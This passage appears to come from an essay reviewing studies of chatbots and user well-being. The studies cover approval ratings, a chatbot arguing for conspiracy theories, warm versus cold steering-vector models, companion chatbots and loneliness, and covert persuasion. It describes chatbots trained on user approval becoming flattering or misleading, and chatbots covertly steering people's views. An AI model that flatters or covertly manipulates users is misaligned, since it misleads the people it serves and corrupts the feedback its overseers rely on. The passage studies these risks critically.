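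Among users who showed signs of actual harm, approval was above average for those who had apparently adopted a false belief and well below average for those who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. Some in the second group had sent a message that the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it because it didn't sound like them. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that people recognize, but they can miss harm that people don't, as when a man comes to believe that his neighbors are spying on him and credits the chatbot with showing him the truth.

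*AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about false beliefs. In the experiment, 3,996 Americans talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, but people found it more informative and collaative when it argued for the theory, and they trusted AI more afterward. A company that used those ratings to train its chatbot would therefore be training it to mislead people.

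Costello and colleagues undid the damage by correcting the false claims afterward. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A user who approves of a misleading conversation may therefore change her mind when she learns the facts, which is a reason to ask her to rate it again afterward.

### A month with a chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the appeal of a friendly chatbot lasts. The researchers made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations. The warmest versions joked, talked about themselves and showed interest in a relationship with the user, while the coldest were formal and impersonal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults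 to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table shows how much higher people scored with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session (0–100) | 11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session (0–100) | 4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | 0.2, could be chance |
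| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | 6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | 5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health after the month (standard deviations) | 0.04, could be chance |

The friendly chatbots' extra appeal mostly faded within a month, as a result of hedonic adaptation. Talking to them also improved people's mood slightly more, but that advantage faded too. The margin of error for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the friendlier versions are unlikely to have had even a small effect on it, good or bad.

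Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as becoming more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings vary from week to week, so comparing the two versions of the chatbot gives better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

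Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a craving and then satisfies it, is an extreme version of this. On the simplest desire theory, a chatbot that creates a want for its own company and then supplies it makes the user better off. Parfit's proposal to count only preferences about one's life as a whole avoids that result, since a woman who misses her chatbot at night might still prefer a life in which she didn't. Kirk and colleagues did not ask about such preferences. The increase in sadness at the end of conversations came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and being sad to lose something for good is not much like craving it.

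Talking about personal matters did no good either. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss politics. The politics group did better than people in a separate study who talked to a chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies, but the comparison suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

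*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long trial in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot than before it. They were also less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' results, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the chatbots did not cause all of the improvement. The analysis left out anyone who had missed a day.

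*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most often cited for the opposite view. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Those who spent the most time using it were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

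People chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation. A participant whose boyfriend moved out in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, without one causing the other. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays and the season.

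Even the comparison of voice and text is only partly experimental. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day instead of four. Adjusting for time therefore compares relatively light voice users with relatively heavy text users, and these may be different kinds of people.

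*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also reports that, among people who kept using social chatbots between two surveys, heavier use predicted lower well-being later. Time spent with other people explained only a small part of this link. Again, nobody assigned the participants to use a chatbot more or less.

Satisfaction and benefit can also occur together. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. Participants had to use the app twice a week but used it about 3.5 days a week on average. Students with the app maintained positive feelings better than those without it, and their resilience rose. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who rarely opened it, so selecting only the keenest users cannot explain the gains. Flourish's designers built it to improve well-being, while the chatbots in the other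 trials were general-purpose systems or companions.

People may also like a chatbot because it is familiar. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations or their answers to a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information.

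### How far AI can move attitudes

If AI systems could change what people want at will, their users' contentment would be very weak evidence of well-being. The systems are persuasive when people set out to argue with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covered 18,978 conversations, AI changed people's views on social and political issues more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. It also led people to give more money to charity.

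Some writers doubt that AI persuades people much outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental results but finds no sign of the same power in the real world, even though every political campaign can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve. He distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

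In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence in everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

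The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate, Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies.

This is reassuring about politics, but it is weaker evidence about people's wants for their own lives. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so it has few chances to influence their views. It has far more chances to influence someone who describes her marriage to it every night, though she knows a great deal about her marriage, which should make her harder to mislead. An experiment could test how much a chatbot influences such personal wants by having it lean slightly toward one view of,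 say, working long hours, but participants would need to agree in advance to some kind of covert influence.

Telling people about the influence weakens it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation disclosing that the chatbot aimed to persuade them and quoting its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues. A label had only a small effect. Researchers could test contentment in a similar way, by telling users that training on approval has made a chatbot more agreeable and then asking them to rate it again.

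### Going without

One of the five questions for telling harmful adaptation from sound adjustment is whether a preference survives real access to the alternative. For a product that people use every day, the alternative is life without it, and social media research offers one way to test this. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. From those who asked for less than $102, the researchers randomly chose a group and paid them to deactivate.

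*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that people who went without Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being. Afterwards, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group and asked for less money to stay off it than they had at the start. Part of the amount they first asked for seems to have reflected habit or a poor forecast of life without Facebook. But they still wanted money to stay off it, so habit didn't explain all of its value to them.

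The experiment excluded the people who valued Facebook most, who might have missed it badly. It also couldn't show participants what life would be like if their friends left Facebook too. After a month without it, participants may also have got used to its absence. Former colostomy patients' low opinion of life with a colostomy raised a similar doubt.

A chatbot trial could deal with the last problem by paying some daily users to stop for a month and giving a chatbot to some people who had never used one. Suppose daily users ask for $60 to give up the chatbot for another month, but only $35 if they have just spent a month without it. If new users also ask for $60 after a month with the chatbot, most of the difference probably comes from what people have recently got used to. If new users ask for only $35, the same as the people who stopped, long use seems to have raised the amount daily users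 ask for.

Half of such an experiment already exists. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for three weeks. Four weeks after that period ended, the researchers checked how much each group had kept up its activity. The word games are a useful comparison because people may keep up any daily activity for a while.

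### Whether to believe contented users

The research on disability is a reason not to dismiss people who say that a chatbot has made their lives better. Healthy people guessed that dialysis patients' moods were much worse than they were. Someone who imagines a widower talking to Replika in the evening may picture the screen and forget his garden, his grandchildren and the lunch he had with a friend. No study of AI companions has measured users' moods from hour to hour and compared them with outsiders' guesses, so we don't know whether critics are making the same kind of mistake.

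Barnes's challenge also applies to a critic who says that the widower is content only because the chatbot has shaped what he wants. His late wife, his parents and fifty years of advertising shaped his wants too, so the critic needs independent evidence that something is wrong, such as friends he no longer sees or money he can't afford to spend.

Most users can also close an app or switch to a competitor, whereas Jayamma could not easily find another kiln that paid women fairly. The experiments show that users keep at least some of their judgment. They tired of the friendlier chatbots, saw that these were no more helpful, and gave low ratings to conversations they regretted.

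The case against trusting users' contentment rests on how AI systems are trained. A wife who always told her husband he was right would have to live with the results, and most friends have their own reasons to object when someone behaves badly. A chatbot trained on approval has no such check unless its developers build one in. Each round of training also favors new ways of pleasing users, and some of those will work on people who are not benefiting.

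Training a chatbot on users' ratings makes a good rating less informative over time, just as strong adaptation would make a report of satisfaction less informative. Suppose training raises the share of thumbs-up from 80% to 85% among users whom the chatbot serves well, and from 40% to 70% among those it serves badly. Users look happier on average, but a thumbs-up that once doubled the odds that the chatbot had served the user well now raises them by only about a fifth. Companies can avoid this by judging their systems partly on measures that aren't used in training, such as whether users made up with people they had quarreled with.

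In future, people may also be unable to compare their lives with an alternative, a comparison that helped to settle earlier cases. The women in Andhra Pradesh remembered life before the government program and could say that they would not go back. Adults today remember life without chatbots, but a child who has always taken her worries to one will be more like the people Sen described, who had never known an alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys showing that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults already turn to chatbots for personal support.

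The other is an unaffected group. Researchers could measure how women leaders affected girls' ambitions in West Bengal because other villages had never reserved the post for a woman. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, so most had not. But a woman who never uses a chatbot may still be affected by a sister who does and has become less willing to apologize. As use spreads, comparing users with non-users will miss more of these indirect effects. People may also start to approve of the technology partly because it seems here to stay, as some did with the bottle ban in San Francisco.

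Neither problem is complete yet, so researchers have reason to act soon. In towns or schools where few people use chatbots for personal advice, they could record how satisfied people are with their friendships and how they settle quarrels. If some of those schools, chosen by lottery, then introduced a chatbot a year before the others, researchers could compare whole groups of friends instead of individual users.
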